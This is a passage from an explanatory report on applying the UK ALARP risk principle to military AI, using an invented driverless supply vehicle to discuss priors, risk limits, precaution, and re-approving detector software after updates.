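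The reason is the analysts' prior, their starting belief. Di Francesco and colleagues chose a uniform prior, which has the same effect as adding one imaginary radiograph for each of the four possible answers. For lack of penetration, the network then has 61 correct answers and 3 wrong ones, one of which is "sound", so it has a 1 in 64 chance of calling such a weld sound. That imaginary miss costs £97,500 / 64, or about £1,520. Without the imaginary results, the network would cost £3,000, which is £350 less than the inspector.

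The choice of prior changes the ranking only for lack of penetration. The network missed 2 of the 64 cracked welds and 7 of the 45 porous ones, which makes the inspector cheaper for those defects whatever the prior. For lack of penetration, the network is cheaper only if it misses fewer than about 1 defect in 270, and 60 successes are too few to show that. With the same prior, it would need about 270 successes without a miss. If the prior added a tenth of a radiograph for each answer instead of a whole one, the existing 60 would be enough to make the network cheaper, at about £3,160.

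A uniform prior gives every class equal probability, which means assuming, before any testing, that the network will classify a quarter of these defective welds as sound. That is pessimistic for a trained network, but pessimism may be sensible when a missed defect can rupture a pressure vessel.

The ranking also depends on the inspector's accuracy. Di Francesco and colleagues assume a perfect inspector, which they call unrealistic but chose as the hardest benchmark for the network. With their other figures unchanged, an inspector who missed more than about 1 in 80 of the welds lacking penetration would cost more than the network.

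### What is another test worth?

Value-of-information analysis sets an upper limit on what any further test could be worth. The analyst calculates the expected cost of the best choice today, then subtracts the expected cost if the project could learn the truth before choosing.

For welds that lack penetration, the inspector is currently the best choice. Under the uniform prior, there is about a 20% chance that the network's true miss rate is low enough to make it cheaper than the inspector. If a test showed this, the project could switch to the network and save some of the inspector's fees. Averaged over all the possibilities, Di Francesco and colleagues value perfect information at £5,107 for every 100 radiographs showing this defect. For sound welds they value it at nothing, because no result is expected to change the best choice. They conclude that a project should test where the result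 could change a decision, which may not be where it is most uncertain.

That is good advice, but they also say that model risk reaches ALARP when more verification would cost more than it is worth. That is a disproportion factor of 1, whereas HSE requires the cost to be grossly disproportionate. Further testing also wouldn't make any weld safer in this example, because the project would already be using an inspector who never misses a defect. The £5,107 is what it might save by relying on the network instead. A team that used this figure to stop testing would have made an economic decision, and would still need to show that the remaining risk was ALARP.

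In the supply vehicle example, the method does affect safety. Suppose the army thinks its detector is equally likely to miss 1 person in 10,000 or 1 in 50,000 (invented figures). With a factor of 3 and £2 million per death, it may have to spend up to £5.4 million on the second sensor in the first case, but only £1.08 million in the second. The average is £3.24 million, so without more information the army should buy the £3 million sensor.

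If a trial could reveal the true rate, the army would avoid buying the sensor in the second case. It would save £3 million and forgo a benefit worth £1.08 million with the factor of 3 applied, for a net gain of £1.92 million. Since that case has a 50% chance, the information is worth up to £960,000. A trial of 30,000 encounters would leave some uncertainty about the rate and would be worth about £600,000. If it cost more than that, the army should buy the sensor without running the trial.

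The choice of prior can also determine whether the vehicle appears tolerable. After 3,000 clean encounters, a uniform prior gives an estimated miss rate of about 1 in 3,000 and a yearly risk of 1 in 600 per soldier, which is above the limit. The Jeffreys prior, another standard choice, adds only half an imaginary miss, so it gives a miss rate of about 1 in 6,000 and a yearly risk of 1 in 1,200, which is below the limit. A User who saw only one result would not know that the other was possible. The safety case should therefore show both results and explain what evidence supports the chosen prior.

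### Comparing the AI with what it replaces

A team could avoid estimating an absolute risk by comparing the AI with the existing system. When AI supplements or replaces an existing approach, the Ministry of Defence requires teams to consider whether the old performance targets are still acceptable. If they are, the team may be able to argue that the new system is "globally at least equivalent" (GALE), meaning no worse overall. The ministry's example is route planning, where the risk of failure should be no greater than when a person planned the route.

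This is appealing because soldiers already die in accidents with crewed lorries, and it would be odd to reject a safer vehicle just because nobody could say exactly how safe it was.

But the lorries' risk may also be uncertain. Suppose, as another invented example, that they have killed two people on the same routes in the past ten years. That averages 0.2 deaths a year, but with so few deaths the true rate could be from about 0.02 to 0.7. The driverless fleet's rate could be as high as 1, so the army would be comparing two very uncertain numbers. The lorries' record might also include night driving, which the new vehicle will never do.

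Makers of driverless cars have the same difficulty. Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles*, discuss "positive risk balance", the claim that driverless cars cause less harm than human drivers. They consider this criterion inadequate on its own, largely because a comparable human baseline is hard to find.

An equal or better average can also hide a shift of risk from one group to another. In one of their hypothetical cases, total road deaths fall by half but pedestrian deaths double. The supply vehicle could easily shift risk in the same way. If the lorries' 0.2 deaths a year consist of 0.15 drivers and 0.05 people on foot, a driverless fleet that kills 0.1 people on foot halves the total but doubles the danger to anyone walking near the track. Those people may be villagers, for whom HSE's limit is ten times stricter.

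Heidy Khlaaf and Sarah Myers West reject average human performance as a threshold for military AI in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, because AI fails in distinctly and unpredictably different ways from humans. Koopman and Widen acknowledge that human drivers also make every type of mistake in their list of robotaxi incidents, but the pattern of mistakes is still likely to differ. If one vehicle's detector misses people in sand-coloured smocks, fifty vehicles with the same detector will share that blind spot, which would be rare among fifty lorry drivers.

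Even a perfect comparison would not show that the risk is ALARP. If the driverless fleet were as dangerous as the lorries and a £3 million sensor would avert 0.9 deaths, the army would still have to buy the sensor. The lorries may also be a poor standard for a new vehicle. Under HSE's *Assessing compliance with the law in individual cases*, new equipment has to meet current good practice, while existing equipment has to meet it only as far as the law requires. A driverless vehicle only as safe as a 20-year-old lorry could therefore fall short of what HSE would expect of a new design.

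GALE is more useful for ruling systems out. If a vehicle is clearly worse than the lorry it replaces and has no compensating advantage, the User hardly needs an ALARP calculation to reject it.

### What counts as good practice for a learned component?

Most employers never have to work out a miss rate, because they can follow good practice instead. According to HSE's *HID's approach to ALARP decisions*, they must still show that the practice is relevant and up to date. An army with 3,000 encounters without a miss would be in a much better position if it could point to an accepted way to build and test person detectors.

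According to the Ministry of Defence, a team planning an AI project will typically aim to define "recognised good practice standards" for code, data and testing, but the Ministry doesn't list them. The AMLAS method and the technical report ISO/IEC TR 5469, both described in the previous section, are reasonable candidates. They help a team organise its work and evidence. However, a team could follow AMLAS faithfully and still produce a detector that misses 1 person in 1,000, if that was its initial target.

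Good practice in HSE's sense includes a judgement that the remaining risk is low enough. HSE bases the good practice it establishes on its own risk assessment, so an employer who complies is indirectly relying on that assessment. The methods for learned components have no such assessment. Producing one would require knowing how detectors built in a particular way perform in service, which nobody knows yet.

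Armies could gather this evidence faster by pooling their records. Five fleets like the hypothetical one would together encounter 50,000 people a year and could reach 15,000 encounters in under four months. The result would apply to all five only if they used the same detector in similar conditions. The armies would also have to record and share misses that hurt nobody.

Until then, the team has no good practice to rely on and must do the calculation it hoped to avoid. HSE's *Expert guidance on risk management* says its ALARP guidance is intended partly for unusual work where good practice doesn't yet exist. In such cases, HSE's *The UK regulatory approach to the management of risks* calls for a risk assessment, with a bias towards safety to allow for uncertainty.

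The same document requires employers to apply authoritative good practice, where it exists, whatever the estimated risk. So a User who can't yet judge the detector can still reject a vehicle that lacks ordinary protections, such as well-maintained brakes.

### Taking precaution

A bias towards safety needs some rules, or it can justify almost any restriction. HSE distinguishes ignorance, where nobody has thought of a hazard, from three kinds of uncertainty about hazards that people have identified:

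| Kind of doubt | Supply-vehicle example | HSE's response |
|---|---|---|
| Ignorance | Nobody considered soldiers sleeping under a parked vehicle | Consult widely and work openly |
| Knowledge uncertainty | The detector has met only 3,000 people | Use confidence limits and test how much each assumption matters |
| Modelling uncertainty | The trial may not resemble the real route | Invite peer review and consider rival explanations |
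| Limited predictability | Faint changes to an image can change the detector's score | Accept that some behaviour may be unpredictable |

The upper bound of 1 in 1,000 covers only knowledge uncertainty. If the trial included no sand-coloured smocks, the true rate could be higher than the bound.

HSE invokes the precautionary principle when there is good reason to think that serious harm might occur and the uncertainty is too great for an ordinary risk assessment. That reason can be a similarity to a known danger or a sound theory of how the harm would happen. A heavy vehicle that steers itself among soldiers easily meets the first condition. It is less clear that the uncertainty is too great for an ordinary assessment, since the army can at least put an upper limit on the miss rate if it trusts the trial.

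Regulators can apply the precautionary principle without imposing a ban. The Regulatory Policy Committee, which scrutinises the evidence for British regulations, cites government guidance that the principle exists to let officials decide despite scientific uncertainty. HSE assumes a credible bad scenario and controls the risk as if it were true. For example, it might assume that a chemical suspected of causing cancer does cause it. The scenario can range from the most likely worst case to the worst case possible, depending on how much is uncertain.

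For the supply vehicle, a credible bad scenario is a miss rate of 1 in 1,000. The army would have to cut the risk by a factor of five to reach the limit for workers. It could limit the fleet to routes where it meets 2,000 people a year instead of 10,000, or drive slowly enough that a miss kills 1 time in 50 instead of 1 in 10. In the worst possible scenario, the detector misses everyone in certain clothing, and the army would need a safeguard that doesn't depend on the detector, such as a fence or the laser scanner.

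These restrictions should last only as long as the doubt does. To reach 15,000 clean encounters, the army needs another 12,000. Restricted service would take six years to provide them at 2,000 a year, while a test track would take about 1,000 hours at five minutes each. Cancelling the track tests would therefore keep the restrictions in place for years longer than necessary.

HSE also warns against treating a lack of evidence of risk as proof that there is none, although it accepts that a thorough and persistent search that finds nothing may be informative. By that standard, 3,000 encounters without a failure are mildly encouraging, and would be more so if the testers had tried hard to make the detector fail.

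### Can ALARP be both too strict and too lax?

Koopman and Widen think a risk can be judged ALARP when its size is uncertain, at least for new technology. Car-safety standards typically require only that no unreasonable risk remains. ALARP is stricter because it requires further reductions whenever they are practicable. Under ALARP, a maker whose vehicle was already acceptably safe would still have to add sensors until the next one cost too much.

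The laxity comes from the same word, "practicable". There may be no practicable way to reduce an immature technology's risk to a level that the people affected would accept. If ALARP requires only that the owner do everything practicable, a very dangerous machine can pass because nobody knows how to make it safer.

British practice addresses this by requiring a risk to be tolerable as well as ALARP. A vehicle that exposes each soldier to a risk of 1 in 200 a year would normally fail, even if no further improvement was possible. But the team can only apply this requirement if it knows the size of the risk. When the test record is consistent with both 1 in 2,000 and 1 in 200, the team can't tell whether the risk is tolerable, and a User who is keen to have the vehicle may focus on the many practicable measures already taken. Koopman and Widen's criticism is therefore strongest when there is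 little evidence about the size of the risk.

They propose defining safety as meeting a set of constraints, of which an acceptable total risk is only one. The army might require, for instance, that people on foot face no more danger than they did from crewed lorries. That constraint would prevent the shift of risk described above, but the army would have to estimate another uncertain number.

### Fixed limits that the public can see

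Khlaaf and Myers West want society to decide how much risk is acceptable before anyone assesses a military AI system. In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, they draw on Chauncey Starr, an engineer who worked on the Manhattan Project and later helped found nuclear risk analysis. Starr proposed an upper limit for nuclear power of about 1 death per 10,000 people a year, the same as HSE's later limit for the public. He also held that in a democracy, technical experts should only measure the risk and leave others to decide whether to accept it.

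AI has no comparable agreed limit. Khlaaf and Myers West argue that companies have used a supposed arms race with China to justify lower standards. They are mainly concerned about the use of general-purpose models in American national security. Britain already has published limits for risks at work, but the ministry can change them depending on the operating circumstances, and Khlaaf and Myers West worry about this kind of flexibility.

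A fixed limit doesn't remove the uncertainty. HSE's figure of 1 in 1,000 can't settle whether the supply vehicle passes after 3,000 encounters, because it doesn't state how confident the army must be that the risk is below the limit. If the rule were "95% confidence that no soldier's yearly risk exceeds 1 in 1,000", the vehicle would fail today and could pass after 15,000 clean encounters. A supplier could plan for this rule, and a User under pressure couldn't quietly relax it.

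An objection to relying on such limits is that the estimates may be too poor. In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) consider risk estimates for the most capable general-purpose models still highly unreliable. They argue that fixed limits can keep a company's decisions in line with public concerns and make it harder for the company to talk itself into accepting a risk. But a limit also gives the company an incentive to produce low estimates. They therefore recommend that risk limits inform decisions without determining them, and that developers use them to set other thresholds that are easier to measure.

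The supply vehicle is a much easier case than the chatbot, because testers can count how often a detector misses people but can't run thousands of trials of a terrorist using a chatbot. The army could work back from a risk of 1 in 1,000 per soldier to a miss rate of 1 in 5,000, and make that rate a condition of entering service. The condition would be valid only while the other figures, such as the 10,000 encounters a year, remained accurate. Meeting it would make the risk tolerable, but the risk wouldn't be ALARP if a cheap improvement were still available.

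### When waiting also costs lives

Precaution and fixed limits both delay new equipment, and the old equipment continues to kill people in the meantime. Similarly, Di Francesco and colleagues think that excessive pessimism in engineering keeps useful models out and that existing practice carries its own risks. In the foreword to its AI directive, the Ministry of Defence lists reconnaissance and bomb disposal as tasks in which AI could keep people out of danger.

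The argument is sound in principle. To put numbers on it, suppose the supply routes become more dangerous, and mines and ambushes would kill 0.5 drivers a year if the lorries stayed crewed (an invented figure that ignores other accidents). A driverless fleet would kill 0.1 people a year if the detector misses 1 person in 10,000, and 1 a year if it misses 1 in 1,000. The army could field the vehicles now, or first test them for the 1,000 hours on the track, which would take about six months of ordinary working weeks. In 12,000 encounters, the better detector would miss about 1 person and the worse one about 12, so the test would almost always tell them apart.

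If the detector is the better one, six months' delay leads to 0.2 more deaths on average. If it is the worse one, the test saves 5 lives over ten years, because the army keeps its lorries (assuming it wouldn't otherwise have noticed the problem in service). Testing first therefore saves lives on average if there is more than about a 4% chance that the detector is the worse one.

In a campaign that lasts only a year, the delay loses the same number of lives, but the test can save only 0.5. Testing first is better only if the chance that the detector is the worse one is above about 29%. A commander in a short, intense war could therefore reasonably accept less evidence than a procurement team in peacetime. Someone who cites lives lost to delay should be able to say how many, and compare them with the lives that further testing might save.

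### May military advantage count?

Saving drivers' lives is a safety benefit, and few people would object to counting it. Military advantage is harder to classify. A driverless fleet might let the army hold a position it would otherwise lose, and the team might want to weigh that benefit against the risk to people on foot.

The nearest civilian parallel is nuclear power. When HSE considered the risks from nuclear power stations, it examined only the safeguards and how operators should apply them, and left Parliament to weigh the benefits against the risks. On this approach, ministers and commanders decide whether an operation is worth its dangers, and the ALARP judgement covers only whether the army has taken every reasonably practicable precaution in carrying it out.

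That narrower judgement can still include military effects that a precaution would cause, because Ministry policy lets teams count delay and operational effects as part of the sacrifice. If the second sensor made the vehicle stop so often that deliveries failed, those failures would count. With a factor of 3, the army could refuse the £3 million sensor only if it valued them at more than £2.4 million over the fleet's life.

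But if the sensor has no effect on deliveries, the fleet is worth just as much to the army with the sensor fitted. The military advantage, however great, is a reason to have the vehicles but not to leave out the sensor. This distinction would rule out many claims that a system is too important to delay for safety work, though not those where the work takes time that the army lacks.

The American approach is more permissive. Koopman and Widen note that under the Department of Defense's safety standard, an official might accept a risk without reducing it because the overall balance is favourable, especially when forces urgently need the capability. In Britain, a similar argument could support the ministry's exception for intolerable risks in combat, but it could not justify omitting a cheap precaution.

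A team should also avoid counting the same advantage twice. If a commander has already accepted a risk above the normal limit because the position must have supplies, the need for those supplies can't be used again to argue that every precaution is disproportionate. The safety case should state where it counts the military benefit and who decided how much that benefit was worth. Otherwise the project team will in effect have made a decision that HSE, in the nuclear case, thought Parliament should make.

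## Does the judgement survive a change of software, mission or enemy?

The User's signature on the supply vehicle's safety case report covers one version of the detector, in one kind of vehicle, on known routes, against an enemy who behaves roughly as expected. The ALARP judgement has the same limits, and it can lapse even if the software doesn't change. On the invented figures used earlier, each of the 200 soldiers faces a yearly risk of 1 in 2,000. If a busier campaign doubles the fleet's encounters to 20,000 a year, that risk reaches the limit of 1 in 1,000, even though the detector works as well as before.

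### What reopens the judgement

| Change | Why the old judgement may fail | What the Ministry of Defence requires |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining | The new weights may lose an old ability | Test existing and new behaviour (paragraph 172 of the AI directive) |
| New processor or operating system | The detector may run more slowly, so the vehicle brakes later | Demonstrate that performance is still satisfactory (paragraph 176) |
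| New theatre | Clothing, ground and traffic differ | Monitor whether the system is still inside its operational design domain (ODD) (paragraph 179) |
| Enemy adaptation | The enemy looks for conditions that the detector handles badly | Monitor performance (paragraph 180) |
| Newly practicable safety measure | Its cost may no longer be grossly disproportionate | Reduce the risk again, under the general ALARP duty |

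The last row is easy to overlook because nothing about the vehicle has changed. Suppose the army has fitted the second sensor and refuses a £900,000 radar that would prevent the remaining 0.1 expected deaths, because by the earlier calculation it need spend only £600,000 on doing so. Three years later the radar's price falls to £300,000. It would now avert only 0.07 deaths, but that still obliges the army to spend up to £420,000, so it must buy the radar. (All these figures are invented.)

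*Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021), which Bloomfield and colleagues wrote for Dstl, treats the safety case as a "living document" that the team reviews and reissues after each design change. It also points out that leaving a system unchanged may be riskier than changing it, for example after someone finds a critical flaw.

### What one version's record can show

If the supplier updates the detector every two weeks, each version meets about 385 people before it is replaced. Even 385 encounters without a miss would show only that the detector misses fewer than about 0.8% of people, with 95% confidence, by the earlier sample-size formula. At that rate the fleet would kill nearly eight people a year, and each soldier's yearly risk would be about 1 in 26.

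To show that the risk is tolerable, the army needs about 15,000 clean encounters, which would take 18 months, and the software would go through 39 versions in that time. Unless the earlier versions' encounters provide some evidence about the version in use, the fleet's service record can never provide enough.

### How much earlier evidence counts

Salako, Strigini and Zhao (2021), in *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety*, explain that the electronics standard IEC 61508 accepts past operation as evidence only for an identical system in identical conditions. They consider this too strict, because small changes can ruin a system's reliability but rarely do.

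*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) offers a middle course based on conservative Bayesian inference, the worst-case method described earlier. The assessor states a confidence φ that the new version is no worse than the old one. In the paper's example, a driverless car has covered 69 million miles without a death. Given strong confidence in its design, that is enough to show that it is as safe as a human driver. A new version needs no further miles if φ is 100%, about 19 million if φ is 99%, and about 170 million if φ is 80%.

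The same method works for the supply vehicle. Suppose that before any testing the assessor is 90% confident that the old detector misses no more than 1 person in 100,000. The army wants 95% confidence that the new one misses no more than 1 in 10,000. After *a* clean encounters with the old version and *b* with the new, the guaranteed confidence is

*G* / (*G* + *S* + *N*)

where each term covers one possibility:

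- *G* = (φ − 0.1) × (1 − 0.00001)^(*a* + *b*), if both versions are good
- *S* = 0.1 × (1 − 0.0001)^(*a* + *b*), if both are just over the limit
- *N* = (1 − φ) × (1 − 0.0001)^*b*, if the old version was perfect and only the new one is over the limit

| Confidence that the update is no worse (φ) | Clean encounters the new version needs after 8,300 with the old | After 30,000 with the old |
|---|---|---|
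| 100% | None | None |
| 99% | 2,400 | None |
| 95% | 9,100 | 5,600 |
| 80% | 22,000 | 22,000 |

The 8,300 figure is the number of encounters the old version needed for 95% confidence. At 385 encounters a fortnight, even the 2,400 in the second row would take three months.

The bottom row is counterintuitive, because an assessor who ignored the old version and started with 90% confidence in the new one would need only 8,300 encounters. Zhao and colleagues explain a similar result in their example. The calculation gives the strong initial confidence to the old version and assumes only that the new one is probably no worse. The old version's long clean record can't remove the remaining doubt about the new one, because a perfect old detector would have produced that record whether or not the update made the detector worse.

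So the army needs good grounds for a high φ. Salako and colleagues would base the doubt partly on how often similar fixes have made a system less reliable. By Littlewood and Strigini's rule for a supplier's record, 99% confidence requires 98 harmless updates in a row. That is nearly four years of fortnightly updates, and someone has to show that each was harmless. The doubts also add up over successive updates. If each update independently has a 1% chance of making the detector worse, there is a 77% chance that none of a year's 26 updates does so.

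Some changes justify much more confidence than others. Salako and colleagues describe adding an independent safety monitor to an existing system. The new system can fail only where the old one would have failed, so it is very unlikely to be worse. Retraining offers no such guarantee because it can change every weight. The army could restore most of that guarantee by keeping the old detector alongside the new one and having the vehicle brake when either reports a person. The vehicle would then miss only people whom both detectors miss, but it would also stop for both detectors' false alarms.

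Later extensions of the method help less here. Salako and Muhammad cite work that uses prior confidence that the software has no faults, which nobody can claim for a person detector. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, consider an unchanged car that moves from winter to summer driving in the same city. With 90% confidence that summer is no more dangerous, 1,000 clean winter scenarios replace only about 120 summer ones. They omit the proof, so an assessor should check that figure before relying on it, and they leave software updates to future work. An army moving its vehicles from a dry range to a snowy front couldn't use this calculation, because it would have no reason to think the new conditions were no more dangerous.

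### Testing an update before it controls the vehicle

The army can check an updated system without waiting for new encounters in service. The Ministry of Defence requires tests of both its existing and new behaviour. These can include regression tests, which repeat earlier tests to see whether the update has broken anything. One danger is "catastrophic forgetting", in which a network loses an old ability as it learns from new data. For example, a detector retrained on sand-coloured smocks might start to miss people in dark clothing.

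As an earlier section showed, a computer could run the detector on 30,000 recorded encounters in less than an hour, so every fortnightly version could face the full test. But if the supplier sees the results and adjusts the next version to suit them, a clean result after 26 rounds may partly mean that the supplier has fitted the detector to the test. The recordings also become outdated, and the fleet meets only 10,000 people a year, so it would need three years to replace them all. Replay is therefore a good way to find abilities that a new version has lost, but it is poor at catching problems that are new to the battlefield.

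The ministry also requires teams to involve users in testing updates and retrained systems. This matters for the supply vehicle's remote operators, who may have learned where the old detector tends to fail and may watch for the wrong problems after an update.

Next, the new version can run on the vehicle without controlling it, processing live images while the old version still triggers the brakes. Reviewers look at every case where the two disagree. A fortnight of this provides 385 up-to-date encounters and adds almost no danger. The comparison can't detect a person both versions miss, or show how soldiers will behave around a vehicle that brakes differently.

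Staged release comes last, and it limits harm better than it detects faults. Suppose a bad update raises the miss rate to 1 in 400. If the army installs it in all 50 vehicles, there is a 62% chance of at least one miss in the first fortnight. If it installs the update in only five, expected harm falls by 90%, but the chance of a miss that would expose the problem falls to about 9%.

Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022), in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety based on past safe operation*, use the bootstrapping described earlier to decide how fast such a release can grow. They calculate a "confidence horizon", the amount of further operation for which the chance of a mishap stays acceptably low. A bigger fleet uses it up sooner. For example, by Littlewood and Strigini's formula, 8,300 clean encounters give a 90% chance of about 920 more without a miss. Fifty vehicles would have that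 many encounters in five weeks, while five vehicles would take nearly a year. The basic model assumes that the probability of failure stays the same, so the army can't apply the horizon to an updated version without also arguing that the new version is no worse.

### Monitoring, reporting and withdrawal

The Ministry of Defence requires teams to monitor both the operating environment and the AI's performance, but lets them choose an "appropriate" rate. Counting deaths would be useless for monitoring the supply vehicle, because it is expected to kill only one person in ten years. Bishop and colleagues distinguish such "lagging" indicators from "leading" ones, such as near misses. The army could record every person the detector found late, and require soldiers to report any vehicle that failed to slow for them, since the vehicle's own log doesn't show people the detector missed.

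Leading indicators have limits too. Zhao and colleagues argue that a falling rate of human takeovers in driverless cars helps with planning but can't by itself support a safety claim. The rate may be falling only because operators trust the cars more.

If an operational system behaves outside acceptable bounds, the directive also requires users to take it out of use until someone at the appropriate level has reviewed it. A rule set in advance makes this requirement easier to follow. The army could, for example, return to the previous version after a single confirmed miss. At a miss rate of 1 in 10,000, that would cause about one unnecessary rollback a year. If the previous version no longer suits current conditions, the army will have to restrict the vehicles instead, perhaps to walking pace on a fenced track. Paragraph 177 requires a clear definition of the approved ODD, so the army should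 tell crews about any new restriction before they drive.

### Who decides that a change is too large?

Paragraph 181 requires processes that maintain assurance when a team intends to modify its AI, and that make sure people understand any change in risk. But paragraphs 172 to 181 do not specify who decides whether a change goes beyond what the safety case covers. Under the rules described earlier, risk owners judge whether the evidence is adequate and must check what is known about a model before reusing or retraining it. The User signs for the risk in service, so the best answer is that the User decides.

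No User could re-examine the whole case every fortnight, but a User could agree beforehand with the supplier on limits to the changes the existing case covers. Retraining on more images of the same kind might be within those limits if the new version passes every regression test. A new camera, a new theatre or a miss in service would go back to the User. The supplier shouldn't decide whether a change is within the limits, because it benefits from a quick release.

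### Updates in Ukraine and the evidence on speed

Armies do face pressure to update software quickly, although the two-week cycle is invented. Goussac and Boulanin conclude from Ukraine's experience that regular software updates are important, and warn that an army can lose an advantage from AI within months as its enemy develops countermeasures. Russian jamming disrupts the links that remote-controlled drones need, for example, so Ukraine has used drones that can carry out part of an attack on their own. Brave1, a state-led initiative founded in April 2023, runs an online market where military units can buy directly from a catalogue of more than 1,000 innovations. Products reportedly pass a legal and ethical review first, but few details of the review are public.

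If the enemy changes within months, an army that spends 18 months collecting 15,000 encounters may have good evidence about conditions that no longer exist. This is a strong reason to update quickly. But Ukraine's attack drones are a poor guide to how much testing a supply vehicle needs, because a drone that misses its target often wastes only the drone, whereas the supply vehicle's misses endanger the army's own soldiers.

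Faster procurement doesn't by itself solve the problem of re-approval. The American Replicator initiative of August 2023 aimed to field thousands of expendable autonomous systems within 18 to 24 months. Goussac and Boulanin find that public documents don't resolve the tension between this speed and thorough safety review. Britain's AI Model Arena, the 2025 pilot described earlier, could shorten re-approval of the model if every new version were tested against the same benchmarks, but it would not shorten re-approval of the whole vehicle.

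Some evidence suggests that fast updating can be safe. The X-62A trials described earlier suggest that engineers can change software quickly while keeping the same safeguard in place. Zhao and colleagues cite a study in which the accident rate of driverless cars appeared constant over time, even though makers typically update the cars during road testing. The updates apparently did no great harm but brought no clear improvement. Neither example compares fast updating with slow updating. The Ministry of Defence warns that continuous development can build up "technical debt", in which hurried choices gradually lower the quality of a design and make failure more likely.

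### When the need is urgent

The minutes of the UK Ministry of Defence's *MOD AI Ethics Advisory Panel* (2024) record a discussion of AI in Urgent Capability Requirements, the process for buying equipment that operations need quickly. Participants noted that less time for testing may make a system's behaviour harder to predict, and suggested that better explanations of that behaviour might compensate. That is doubtful for a learned detector, whose individual decisions may be impossible to explain. Participants also thought it "questionable" to give up robustness and reliability for speed, and said that safety cases might need dynamic reassessment.

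Urgency changes the ALARP balance because delay is part of the sacrifice. Suppose new smocks have raised the rate at which the supply vehicle's detector misses people to 1 in 400, and the supplier offers a patch that should restore it to 1 in 10,000. If the patch works, testing it for two more weeks while the vehicles run without it would lead to about 0.09 extra expected deaths. But if the patch is faulty and the detector misses 1 person in 50, installing it at once would lead to about 0.67 extra expected deaths over the same two weeks. On these invented figures, installing it at once is better if the chance of such a fault is below about 12%.

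That still doesn't justify installing the patch untested. Replaying 300 recorded encounters takes less than a minute of computing and has a more than 99% chance of exposing a miss rate of 1 in 50. Slowing the vehicles while the tests continue may save more lives than either choice. An urgent need can make a two-week trial grossly disproportionate, but hardly a one-hour replay or a temporary speed limit.

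The User must still accept the remaining risk, however urgent the need. A commander who wants the patch tonight can press for a quick decision, but can't accept the risk on the User's behalf. When fast-changing operations leave considerable uncertainty, the Ministry of Defence requires the owners of the resulting risk to understand it and communicate the risks to everyone involved in operating the system. For the supply vehicle, that should include telling the soldiers who walk the track that its detector is new and only partly tested.
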